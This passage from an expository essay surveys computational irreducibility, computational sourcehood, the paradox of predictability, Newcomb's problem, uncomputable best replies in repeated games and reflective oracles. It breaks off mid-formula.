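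Wolfram gave no formal definition of irreducibility, and Zwirn and Delahaye show why one is hard to find. We might call an automaton irreducible if every program that finds row *n* must compute all the earlier rows. But a program could run the whole process with the colours swapped and swap them back at the end, which would avoid producing the original earlier rows without being a real shortcut. We might instead require only that no program be faster than the automaton. Zwirn and Delahaye consider this insufficient because it omits the idea that the program must follow roughly the same path.

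They also considered measuring how complex each row is, or how much computation it takes to produce a row from its shortest description. Neither measure works for yes-or-no questions, since a single "yes" is never complex, however much computation led to it. Irreducibility therefore has to concern how successive results depend on one another. This matters for a theory of choice because the orders "tea" and "coffee" reveal equally little about the deliberation behind them.

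Their final definition applies to any function *f* on the natural numbers, such as the function that takes *n* to the *n*-th row. *T*(*n*) is the time taken by the most efficient machine that computes *f*(*n*) by writing out *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on in order. Another machine *approximates* this enumeration if, on its way to *f*(*n*), it writes a series of intermediate results *r*₁, *r*₂, …, and one fixed program can turn each *r*ᵢ into *f*(*i*) in a time that becomes negligible compared with *T*(*n*)/*n*, the average time the efficient machine spends on each value. The function is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* is such an approximation. The colour-swapping program is no longer a counterexample, because swapping the colours of a row takes very little time.

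Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that there is no faster way to compute an irreducible function. By definition, any machine that computes the function writes the intermediate results as it goes. We can modify the machine to convert each result into the corresponding value of *f* and write that down before continuing. Doing this *n* times adds only a negligible fraction of *T*(*n*). The modified machine enumerates *f*, so it cannot be faster than the most efficient enumerator by more than a constant factor, and neither can the original.

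The theorem applies only if irreducible functions exist, and proving that a particular function is irreducible is much harder. Zwirn and Delahaye list rule 30, rule 110, the factorials and the *n*-th prime number as candidates, but prove no case. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) refines the definition and examines when irreducibility carries over from one function to another. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still described irreducibility as unproved for rule 110, which updates a row of black and white cells, and for Langton's ant, in which an imaginary ant walks across a grid and recolours the squares. Researchers had not proved irreducibility even for these simple automata, so it is a conjecture that human deliberation, a very complicated process, is irreducible.

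### Apparent and actual freedom

Even a proof would not answer the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord's objection that seeming free is not the same as being free. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, quote his verdict that Wolfram's explanation is "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". Irreducibility concerns what an observer can find out and how quickly, but whether the agent controls the choice depends on the agent, not on the observer's computing speed.

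The objection is a serious problem for Wolfram, because he writes that in practice our main criterion for calling a system free seems to be that we cannot readily predict it. By that criterion, rule 30 is free and a person of very steady habits is not. Wolfram also connects irreducibility with responsibility. He holds that young children and animals are less responsible because their computations are less sophisticated, so the outcomes are less free of their environment and underlying rules. But sophistication cannot be enough for responsibility. If brains are computable, rule 110 can carry out any computation that a brain can, yet nobody would hold it responsible for the results.

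Krumm and Müller make the same objection to Lloyd, and propose asking what a prediction must contain instead of how fast it can be made.

### The cook and the safe

Their thought experiment concerns John, an emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup, and on others he makes a Vietnamese soup in memory of his travels. Physics in this story is deterministic and computable. One evening, scientists scan John and his apartment perfectly, lock the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and let the computer simulate the night and the following morning. They confront John with the prediction if the computer finishes before breakfast, and otherwise invite him to watch them open the safe when it finishes.

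In either case the scientists might tell John that his thoughts and feelings that morning made no difference, since last night's physical state was enough to produce the omelette inside the safe. Krumm and Müller reply that this depends on how the computer arrived at the omelette, not on how long it took. If it could get the answer by some unrelated method, with nothing in it that corresponded to John's memory of his wife, John would have reason to worry. But if every successful simulation has to contain a counterpart of that memory, playing the same part in the process, we can identify John with the functionally relevant structures in his brain rather than with the matter that carries them. On this view, John was the source of the decision, and the safe contained a second copy of him.

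They call this property *computational sourcehood*. A process has it if reproducing its outputs typically requires running a computation that contains a copy of its relevant steps. Sourcehood is more demanding than irreducibility because even a very slow simulation must contain the copy. The objection about faster computers doesn't apply to it either, since a faster computer would only run the copy faster.

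Sourcehood is a compatibilist idea, and its force depends on accepting that John is a structure that can exist in two places. It is not enough for free will in the everyday sense. Krumm and Müller expect a large variety of computational processes to have sourcehood, and they use the term "free agency" to avoid suggesting moral responsibility or conscious deliberation.

### A conjecture about universal machines

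Krumm and Müller formalize the story by treating John as a Turing machine *M* and the computer in the safe as a universal machine *U*, which must match *M*'s output but can use any steps to do so. They conjecture that for a large class of machines *M*, *every* universal machine must still, on most inputs, pass through exact copies of *M*'s successive states.

Textbook universal machines work this way. One that the computer scientist Frederick Hennie described in 1977 keeps everything on a single tape. One region holds *M*'s current state and the symbol *M* is scanning, the next holds *M*'s rule table, and the rest holds a copy of *M*'s tape, with a marker at *M*'s head position. *U* looks up the rule that fits the current state and symbol, writes the new symbol, moves the marker left or right, and starts again. At the start of each cycle, anyone who knows the layout can read what *M* would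 be doing at that point.

But the conjecture covers all universal machines, including ones that nobody has designed. Stating it rigorously requires a definition of when one machine "contains" the steps of another. Krumm and Müller first define *U* as simulating *M* if there is a simple *read-out function* that, applied to *U*'s successive configurations, gives *M*'s configurations in the right order and marks the ones in between as meaningless. A configuration is a complete description of a machine at one moment, including its state, tapes and head positions.

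The conjecture cannot hold for every machine *M*. One counterexample is a machine that computes an enormous prime number and then halts without any output, whatever its input. A universal machine *U* could include a test that recognises this program and halts at once, skipping the computation. Adding useless states to the program gives infinitely many machines that *U* can skip in the same way. Krumm and Müller therefore restrict the conjecture to a large class of machines that are neither trivial nor extremely inefficient, although they do not define the class exactly.

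Defining "simple" causes more trouble. If the only permitted read-out function is the one that changes nothing, a machine simulates only machines that behave exactly like itself at every step, and not even Hennie's machine would satisfy the conjecture. If all computable read-out functions are permitted, the definition becomes empty, because even a *clock machine*, which ignores its input and just makes one mark on its tape at every step, counts as simulating every Turing machine *M*. The read-out function can take the input, count the *t* marks, and run *M* for *t* steps itself, so it does all the computation.

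Allowing only fast read-out functions does not solve the problem either. After *t* steps, the clock's tape holds *t* marks, and reading them takes about *t* steps, which is enough time for a read-out function to run *M* for *t* steps. A stricter time limit would prevent the function from reading the tape.

A speed limit also excludes genuine simulations. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that runs *M* step by step but encrypts *M*'s work tape, decrypting only the one or two symbols in use. The key is a sequence of bits that takes exponentially long to compute. All of *M*'s steps occur inside this machine, but no simple read-out function could recover them. The argument is informal and rests on three stated assumptions, but together with the clock it suggests that simplicity is the wrong requirement.

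Their last proposal is that the read-out function should *preserve structure*, meaning that small changes in *M*'s configuration should correspond to small changes in *U*'s. Hennie's machine meets this condition, since changing one symbol on *M*'s tape means changing a few symbols on *U*'s. The encrypted machine should meet it as well, because flipping a bit of *M*'s tape flips one encrypted bit. The clock fails because some machines turn short inputs into enormous outputs. Flipping any one bit of such an output gives a slightly different configuration, and there are far too few clock configurations close to the original to match them all.

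This version depends on what counts as a small change. Krumm and Müller use a measure that essentially counts differing bits, but they doubt it is the best one. They suggest that a good definition may have to compare what configurations do, perhaps with tools from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them. They leave both the definition and the conjecture unsettled. This is a weakness by their own standard, because they consider a workable formal definition necessary for taking the philosophical idea further.

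### An incompatibilist reply

Later work approaches sourcehood in other ways. Azadi's *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) derives autonomous behaviour from undecidability and irreducibility. Clech's *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) discusses Krumm and Müller's idea but does not try to settle the conjecture, because on Clech's incompatibilist view a proof of it would not be enough to establish sourcehood. Even if nobody can reproduce John's choice of breakfast without copying his thoughts, a complete earlier mechanism may still have fixed that choice. An agent is the source of an act, in Clech's sense, only if the laws and the past leave more than one continuation open.

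Clech also disagrees with Krumm and Müller, for whom it makes no difference whether the simulation finishes before or after breakfast. Clech requires the act itself to be the first thing that singles out one continuation within the system made up of the agent and everything that exchanges information with the agent. If the finished prediction were already on a screen in John's kitchen, the system would have singled out the omelette before he cooked it. The same prediction in a sealed safe would not violate this condition, because nothing in the system could use it. John would still not be free by Clech's standard, because the physics in the story is deterministic.

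## Can an agent always defy a prediction it is shown?

Imagine a box with a lamp and two keys, marked "lit" and "dark". Before noon, someone presses a key to predict the lamp's state at noon. The lamp then lights at noon if they pressed "dark" and stays dark if they pressed "lit". Philosophers call such a machine a *counterpredictive device*. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a similar box with a red and a green light, and notes that determinism does not rule out building one.

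Anyone who sees which key the person presses can easily predict what the lamp will do. But the person at the keys cannot enter a correct prediction, even with a faster computer, because the lamp does the opposite of whichever prediction they enter. Unlike the diagonal agent, which contains a supposed universal predictor, the box contains no predictor, and a two-line program can reproduce its behaviour.

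### Predictors inside and outside the universe

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express this in equations. Let *P* be the prediction (0 or 1), *A* the act, and *U*₀ the initial state of a deterministic universe. The laws of nature fix both the prediction and the act, so *P* = *g*(*U*₀) and *A* = *h*(*U*₀). An observer outside the universe makes a separate prediction *P*\*, which can always satisfy *P*\* = *A* because nothing else constrains it. A predictor inside the universe has to satisfy *P* = *A* when the laws have already fixed both values. This gives three equations for two unknowns, which may have no solution. If the agent always does the opposite of the prediction it hears, *P* = *A* becomes *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. For a fatalist who always conforms, it becomes *P* = *P*, and every prediction comes true.

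Suppose a predictor prints 0 by default when it finds no consistent answer. Anyone can then work out that the contrary agent will choose 1. The predictor can compute this too, but it cannot correctly print 1, because the agent would then choose 0.

Rummens and Cuypers claim to have found a single event that no predictor inside the universe could predict, however powerful. The claim is too strong because a second predictor in the next room could print the correct prediction, "1", and show it to nobody. They argue that gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range, so no predictor is completely isolated from the agent. But they also accept that astronomers can ignore the effect of their calculations on Jupiter's orbit, and a printout in the next room is just as unlikely to cause a key on the box to be pressed.

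### Predictions that change what they describe

The idea that predictors face a special problem because they are physical goes back to the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that a calculating machine governed by classical physics cannot fully predict its own future states. As Fink reconstructs the argument in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, each preliminary prediction changes the machine, so the machine needs another prediction that accounts for the change, and so on. Popper also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a machine cannot predict whether it will be able to answer a certain mathematical question about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could reject such questions and print an error message, which would be easy to predict.

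Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, applies a similar idea to human choice in *Man as a Mechanism* (1960). He imagines a "super-scientist" who knows everything about your brain and writes a description of it for you to read. If it describes your breathing, reading it may excite you and change the rate, but the scientist can allow for this and write a figure that will be right once you have read it. MacKay thinks this cannot work if the description covers the part of your brain that will store the description. To allow for the effect, the scientist would have to describe your brain as already being in the state that reading it will produce. Believing the description would therefore make it out of date. MacKay concludes that the description is not "the truth", meaning something anyone would be right to believe, and that your choice is *logically indeterminate* for you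 until you make it, even if your brain is a mechanism.

This conclusion depends on an unusual notion of truth. If someone seals a note saying "the lamp will light" in an envelope and the lamp lights, the note was true, even though entering the same prediction on the keys would have made it false.

Fink instead objects that the scientist could allow for the effect of belief, just as for the effect of breathing. He suspects that a sufficiently powerful algorithm could find a prediction that remains true when the agent learns of it. Fink and MacKay both generalise too far. If *f* describes how the agent reacts, the scientist needs a solution of *P* = *f*(*P*). Some reactions allow a solution, but the box's does not, so no algorithm could find one for the box.

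### Agents that work out the prediction themselves

An agent may also be able to defy a prediction that nobody shows it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes a chooser who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, knows all the predictor's information, and has the means and time to work out what it implies. If the information implied that the chooser would take one option, the chooser would find this out and take another. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

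Knowing that such a chooser will defy the predictor doesn't always tell us what they will choose. Scriven points out that if there are *n* options, it rules out only one of them. With two options it does identify the choice, but only for an observer whose prediction the chooser isn't also trying to defy. A chooser with *n* options can defy at most *n* − 1 predictors at once.

Scriven also proposes an experiment to show that people can defy predictions. Someone guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven does the opposite. There is a one-half chance that the guess differs from what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that every guess differed is 1 in 1,024.

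Rummens and Cuypers find a mistake in Scriven's proof. Complete information about a deterministic universe does imply what the chooser will do, and an outside observer could derive it. The proof rules out only a physical event, the predictor deriving the right answer when the chooser will copy and reverse it. Scriven's result therefore limits who can predict the choice, but does not show that the facts leave the choice open.

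In a more damaging reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson point out that the argument requires both sides to finish their calculations, although how much each must calculate depends on how much the other does. For example, suppose that each has to simulate every step of the other, and that this takes 100 more steps than the other uses. If the predictor has *p* steps available and the chooser has *c*, both can finish only if *p* ≥ *c* + 100 and *c* ≥ *p* + 100, which is impossible.

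Lewis and Richardson call Scriven's hidden assumption, that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time to finish their calculations, the *Compatibility Premise*. Without it, we can say only that every predictor fails against some chooser and that every chooser can be predicted by some predictor. Scriven wanted a single chooser whom no predictor could predict. Giving the chooser unlimited time does not help, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and both might then calculate for ever without the chooser making a choice.

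This reply does not help the person at the keys, because the box has no calculation to copy. Timing matters there only if the prediction may come too late for the agent to react. An announcement made when the agent's hand is already on the ballot paper hardly counts as a prediction, and Rummens and Cuypers exclude such cases by fixing a time for the announcement well before the act.

### What a predictor inside the universe can know

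In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces and positions in nature at one moment and could calculate the whole future from them. Ismael argues that determinism does not imply such an intellect could exist inside the universe. In Newton's physics, a list of past events, however long, never rules out another object whose pull would change what happens next. The list determines the future only if it is complete, and nobody can show that it is complete by adding more events.

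Relativity leads to the same conclusion, because no signal travels faster than light. A flash that left the Moon one second ago will reach Earth in about 0.3 seconds. Nobody on Earth can know about it yet, but its arrival may affect what a light sensor does.

These are good reasons to think that nothing inside the universe could predict everything. But missing information does not explain why the person at the keys fails, since the lamp does not respond to flashes on the Moon. Ismael's separate explanation is that in such cases the prediction is one of the causes of the event. Every causal route from the past to the lamp passes through the key the person presses.

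Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turns the idea that predictors are part of what they predict into a theorem. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version. Let *U* be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on *U*. For each history *u*, *X*(*u*) is the device's setup, including the question it must answer, and *Y*(*u*) is its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. Let Γ(*u*) be a quantity we want to know, such as the colour of a light at noon. The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, it has a setup that always gives the right answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" Formally, for each γ there is a setup *x* such that, in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*, *Y*(*u*) = 1 exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ.

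No device can infer every quantity, because none can infer its own answer *Y*. To infer *Y*, a device would need a setup for the question "Is your answer no?" in which it answered yes exactly when it answered no, which is impossible.

The proof assumes that each answer is yes or no, that the device gives each answer in at least one history, and that inferring a quantity means being right in every history with the relevant setup. A device that was right 99% of the time would not count. The proof assumes nothing about chaos, quantum physics or computing speed, and it applies even to a device that can consult an oracle for uncomputable functions. The definition of inference does not require the answer to come before the event, so the theorem covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

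Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that perfect knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction. But the quantity in the proof is the device's own answer, which another device may be able to infer, so the theorem does not show that any particular human choice is unpredictable. Two devices cannot both infer each other's answers if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. The first device would need a setup in which its answer always matches the second's, and the second would need one in which its answer is always the opposite of the first's. If both setups occurred in the same history, the two answers would have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

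### Public forecasts that come true

Some predictions survive publication even though people react to them. Herbert Simon proved this for elections in 1954, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved it for economic forecasts in the same year. Suppose that a candidate would get 66% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but that sympathy for the underdog costs the candidate one point for every five points in the forecast. A published forecast of *p*% then leads to a result of

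*f*(*p*) = 66 − 0.2*p*.

If the pollster publishes the private figure of 66%, the candidate gets only 52.8%. A correct forecast must satisfy *p* = 66 − 0.2*p*, so *p* = 55. Publishing a forecast of 55% lowers the candidate's share by 11 points, from 66% to the predicted 55%. The pollster can find this figure by repeatedly correcting the forecast before publishing it, from 66 to 52.8, then to 55.44, then to about 54.9, and so on towards 55. Popper's regress of predictions is harmless here because the corrections keep getting smaller.

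This works for any continuous reaction, meaning one without jumps. The result cannot be below 0% or above 100%, so the difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* is 0 and at most zero when *p* is 100. Since the difference never jumps, it must equal zero for some *p*, and that forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion when a forecast covers several quantities at once.

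Scriven objects that real voters' reactions may jump at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose the candidate gets 56% after any forecast of 50% or less, and 46% after any higher forecast. Then no forecast comes true. The pollster also needs to know how voters react. Scriven adds that one contrary voter with enough money to repeat the poll could upset the forecast.

The theorem doesn't apply to a yes-or-no choice because there are no values between the two options. If 1 means "lit" and 0 means "dark", the box has *f*(0) = 1 and *f*(1) = 0, so neither forecast matches the result.

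A prediction can remain correct after the agent sees it if it gives a probability instead of a definite outcome. Suppose a modified box lights its lamp with probability 1 − *p* when someone enters a probability *p* that it will light. A forecast of 50% is then correct. Scriven says a chooser can falsify statistical predictions as easily as individual ones, by doing something (100 − *r*)% of the time if the prediction is *r*%, but this rule fulfils a prediction of 50%. To defy every probability, the chooser needs a rule with a jump, such as always lighting the lamp if the forecast is below 50% and never lighting it otherwise.

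### Newcomb's predictor

The difference between a hidden and a revealed prediction also matters in *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor places two boxes in front of an agent, who can take either the second box alone or both boxes. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

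In the standard version the second box is closed, and philosophers disagree about what the agent should do. People who take one box usually leave with $1 million, but the contents are already in place, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. Either way, the predictor faces no contradiction, because the agent cannot see the prediction. An agent with a fixed rule therefore makes the same choice whatever the prediction was, and a predictor that knows the rule can be right every time. An agent could try to work out the prediction and defy it, as Scriven's chooser does, but Lewis and Richardson's objection would apply.

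If both boxes are transparent, the contents reveal the prediction. An agent's rule now has to cover both cases, which gives four possible rules:

| Agent's rule | If the million is there | If it is not | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one | One box | One box | "One box" |
| Always take both | Both | Both | "Both" |
| Conform | One box | Both | Either |
| Defy | Both | One box | Neither |

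The last agent is equivalent to the lamp box, and no predictor can be right about it under these rules. We can fix this by changing the prediction to what the agent *would* do on seeing the million, and having the predictor put the money in only if the agent would take just one box. There is then a correct prediction for each of the four agents. The defiant agent would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. The agent then takes only that box and gets nothing, and the prediction is still correct.

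### Can people predict their own choices while deliberating?

A person deciding what to do is both predictor and agent. The American philosopher Isaac Levi held that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, so that people cannot assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. In 1977, the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued for the same restriction on theories of rational decision.

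One of their arguments relies on the common idea that the bets someone would accept measure how strongly they believe something. Suppose a café customer values tea £1 more than coffee. A friend offers a bet that costs £99 and returns £100 if the customer orders tea. The customer can accept, order tea and be sure of gaining £1. If the friend had instead offered a bet that costs £99 and returns £102 if the customer orders coffee, the customer could have accepted, ordered coffee and gained £3, which more than makes up for missing the tea. If these bets measured belief, the customer would consider tea at least 99% likely and coffee at least 97% likely, which is absurd. Levi and Spohn also argued that such probabilities would be useless because they play no part in working out which option is best.

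The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in 2002 and concluded that people can predict their own choice while deliberating about it. The betting argument shows that bets are a bad way to measure a person's belief about what they will choose, because offering a bet changes what they will do, but it doesn't show that they have no such belief. Lloyd, who always ordered chile rellenos at the Santa Fe restaurant, could have noticed the pattern, expected to order them again and still read the menu with an open mind. He could also have used that expectation to decide how much money to bring, even if it didn't help him choose a dish.

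Fink defends a weaker restriction, that a person cannot consciously think "I will order tea" while treating both drinks as open options. But people do not always keep everything they know in mind, so someone could learn a true prediction of their choice, think about something else, and later go back to weighing the options. Fink admits that this would seem "a little schizophrenic", but sees no logical contradiction in it.

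Ismael explains why predicting one's own decision differs from predicting an eclipse. If we ask a machine "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays is correct. Similarly, when people ask themselves what they will decide, they answer by deciding, so whatever they answer is correct. Evidence therefore does not restrict the answer, and they can choose the one whose consequences they prefer. In the equations of Rummens and Cuypers, this is the case *P* = *P*.

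On this basis Ismael rejects Lloyd's view that people feel free because they have no general shortcut for predicting their own decisions. Someone with such a shortcut could still use its result as a reason to decide differently. Ismael thinks that this ability to override any revealed prediction explains the feeling of freedom better, and comes closer to describing the freedom we have. Rummens and Cuypers similarly suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions of their behaviour, even in a deterministic universe. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, denies that the paradox supports compatibilism.

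The ability to defy predictions cannot be enough for freedom, because the lamp box has it. Nor does a free agent have to defy every prediction. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone who hears a prediction that they will help a neighbour mend a shed, sees no good reason not to, and helps. The control Rummens and Cuypers have in mind is more selective than the box's. A person might go along with most predictions but reject one on learning that the predictor was trying to manipulate them. This is closer to how people treat advice, but a programmer could give the box the same ability by adding a test for manipulation. An incompatibilist would therefore still ask whether the person could have responded differently to the same prediction.

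## What happens when algorithmic agents must predict each other?

Players in a game have a reason to predict each other, whereas the lamp box does not predict the person at its keys. In *matching pennies*, for example, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are Turing machines with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's program.

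The obvious method is to run the other player's program and choose the winning reply. If both players do this, each simulation starts another, and neither player ever chooses. A cleverer method would not help, because two players cannot both predict correctly and both act on the prediction. Programs without random steps each choose a definite side. The second player loses if the sides match and the first loses if they differ, so one player must have predicted wrongly or failed to act on its prediction.

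The endless simulation and the contradiction are separate problems. Suppose we change the rules so that both players win a dollar when their choices match. Two programs that simulate each other still run for ever, but mutual prediction is no longer contradictory, since both players can expect heads and play heads.

In 1987, the game theorist Ken Binmore imagined players who exchange the code numbers of their programs before a game. A perfectly rational machine should then predict its opponents perfectly, because it has every detail of their design. A universal Turing machine that is not playing can do this by running the opponents' programs, at least if they halt. But it cannot always do so while also playing the game. Binmore wrote that perfect rationality is in this sense "an unattainable ideal".

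Lewis and Richardson similarly argued against Scriven that his chooser and predictor could not both finish their calculations. More powerful machines do not solve the problem either. Fallenstein and colleagues note that a machine with a device for solving the halting problem can predict any ordinary Turing machine, but not, in general, another machine with the same device.

### Opponents with no computable best reply

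Suppose now that only one side predicts. The player knows the opponent's program, which is fixed and never simulates the player. In a single round, the player can run the program and choose the best reply. If the game goes on forever, knowing the program may not be enough to find the best reply.

The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the repeated game, a strategy is a rule that takes all the moves so far and gives the next one. A strategy is a *best reply* to an opponent's strategy if no other strategy scores higher against it.

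In 1994 Vicki Knoblauch proved that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a computable strategy with best replies, none of which is computable. Knoblauch measured success by the long-run average payoff. John Nachbar and William Zame proved a similar result in 1996 for discounted payoffs, which count for less the later they arrive. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, extended Knoblauch's result to almost all two-player games.

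The proofs use two sets of numbers. The set *A* contains every *n* for which program *n*, run on its own number, stops and outputs 0. The set *B* contains every *n* for which program *n* stops on its own number and outputs anything else. If a program never stops on its own number, that number belongs to neither set. Suppose some program *s* always stops and outputs 1 for every member of *A*, 0 for every member of *B*, and either 0 or 1 for every other number. We run *s* on its own number. If it outputs 0, then *s* belongs to *A*, so it should have output 1. If it outputs 1, then *s* belongs to *B*, so it should have output 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program exists. Logicians call two sets like these *recursively inseparable*.

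We can turn this into an opponent by simplifying Dargaj and Simonsen's construction. The opponent cooperates by default, but rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. In round 2ⁿ, the player has to cooperate if *n* belongs to *A* and defect if *n* belongs to *B*. The opponent cannot check the player's answer immediately, so it runs each tested program a little further in every round. If program *n* eventually stops and the player turns out to have misclassified *n*, the opponent defects for ever. This strategy is computable because each round requires only finitely many steps.

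A player who classified every number correctly would never be punished. That player could defect in every round without a test and get 5 each time, and the tests become so rare that the long-run average would be 5. But no computable strategy can classify every number correctly, because an algorithm could then sort *A* from *B* by simulating both players up to round 2ⁿ and checking what the player did. Every computable strategy therefore misclassifies some member of *A* or *B*. The opponent eventually discovers the mistake, and from then on the player gets at most 1 per round, so the long-run average is at most 1 however late the discovery comes.

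The size of this loss depends on using the long-run average, which ignores any finite number of rounds. If payoffs are discounted, a computable strategy can come as close to the best result as we like. It simulates the opponent's replies to every possible series of moves over as many early rounds as matter, perhaps a thousand, and plays the best series. So in Nachbar and Zame's setting, where payoffs are discounted, computable strategies fall short only of the exact optimum.

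### Which games allow this?

Dargaj and Simonsen studied when, in games with long-run average payoffs, an opponent has a computable strategy to which best replies exist but none is computable. They found that this happens if and only if the player's highest possible payoff in one round is greater than their *minmax* payoff, which is what they get when the opponent chooses the most damaging move and they make the best reply to it. (The player also needs at least two possible moves, a requirement that Dargaj and Simonsen include only in their later theorem about equilibria.) One pass through the payoff table is enough to check the payoff condition.

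In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest payoff is 5. The opponent does the most damage by defecting, which limits the player to 1, so the minmax is 1. The condition holds because 5 is greater than 1, and the opponent therefore has a way to punish. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the highest payoff is 1. An opponent that can't randomize must choose a definite move, and the best reply to it wins 1, so the minmax is also 1. The condition fails, and the opponent can't punish a player who can predict the next move. Every computable strategy therefore has a computable best reply, which is to run the opponent's program for the current round and play whatever beats its move.

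In matching pennies, as in rock-paper-scissors, one player can always beat a computable opponent who does not predict back, even though two players cannot predict each other. These results assume that players do not move randomly. Dargaj and Simonsen leave open what happens if they do.

The opponent described above behaves foolishly, because it lets the player exploit it in almost every round. Dargaj and Simonsen therefore also ask whether such strategies can occur in a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This is possible if the player has at least two moves and some equilibrium of the repeated game gives the player more than the minmax. In an equilibrium containing such a strategy, the player's own strategy is uncomputable, so no pair of algorithms can play it. The prisoner's dilemma meets the conditions, because the threat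 of punishment can sustain cooperation at a payoff of 3 per round. *Deadlock*, a related game in which both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, does not meet them, so although it has computable strategies with uncomputable best replies, none of them is part of an equilibrium.

### Waiting for something better

Some opponents have no best reply at all. Dargaj and Simonsen describe a computable strategy that rewards patience. In the prisoner's dilemma, this opponent defects until the player first defects, in round *t*. After that, it defects only in rounds whose number is divisible by *t* + 1 and cooperates in the others. A player who defects from round *t* onwards gets a long-run average of

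(5*t* + 1)/(*t* + 1).

The player's average payoff is 3 if they first defect in round 1, 4.6 in round 9 and 4.96 in round 99. Waiting one more round always raises the average, but a player who waits forever gets 0. Every strategy is therefore worse than some other, so even a player with uncomputable powers could not find a best one.

An agent can face a similar problem without an opponent. In *Decisions over Sequences*, Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026) consider someone who sees an endless series of items from a finite list, one at a time, and must eventually choose. An example is a customer at a sushi conveyor belt that never stops, who prefers tuna to everything else. The customer should take tuna if it ever appears and otherwise the best dish that does, but until tuna appears, can never be sure that the next plate won't be tuna. A Turing machine that always made the best choice would have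 to stop on every series, but on a series without tuna it could never stop without the risk of missing tuna later. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee conclude that rationality, defined as preference maximisation, is incompatible with computability.

They also prove that a rule that stops on every series must always stop within some fixed number of plates. Suppose there were no such number, so that some series left the customer undecided after 10 plates, others after 100, and so on without limit. Because the menu is finite, infinitely many of these series must begin with the same dish. Infinitely many of those must also share the same second dish, and so on. Following these shared beginnings produces one series on which the customer never decides, which contradicts the assumption that the rule always stops. Every computable rule in this setting therefore depends only on a fixed number of initial items,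 and a finite table can implement it. In mathematical terms, such a rule is *continuous*, because two series that agree for long enough always lead to the same choice.

The customer's difficulty is mainly a lack of information about future plates. Even an agent that was not limited to algorithms would face it if the plates arrived one at a time. If the customer knows the program that controls the belt, computability becomes the obstacle, because deciding whether tuna will ever appear is then a version of the halting problem.

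### Reflective oracles

Game theorists usually resolve matching pennies by allowing random choices. If both players toss fair coins, neither can gain by doing anything else, so the coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium. But this does not explain how a player who is an ordinary computing process could reason about another one. Fallenstein and colleagues explain this by giving all the players access to the same *reflective oracle*.

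An oracle is a device that a machine can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. A query to a reflective oracle consists of a machine *M* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. *M* can contain random steps and can consult the same oracle. For machines that are certain to stop with output 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

- If *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle returns 1.
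- If *M* outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle returns 0.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may return 0 or 1 at random, with any odds.

The third rule handles programs designed to contradict the oracle. Consider a "liar" program that queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returned 1, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always returning 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle returns 1 with probability one half, so does the program, and this is the case in which the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

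The modified lamp box had a similar solution, but a chooser whose rule had a jump could still make every announced probability wrong. Machines with a reflective oracle cannot follow such a rule, because they receive only the oracle's answers and not the exact probability. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist using a generalisation of the fixed-point theorem behind self-fulfilling election forecasts.

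An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. It first describes a machine *E* that outputs 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2,

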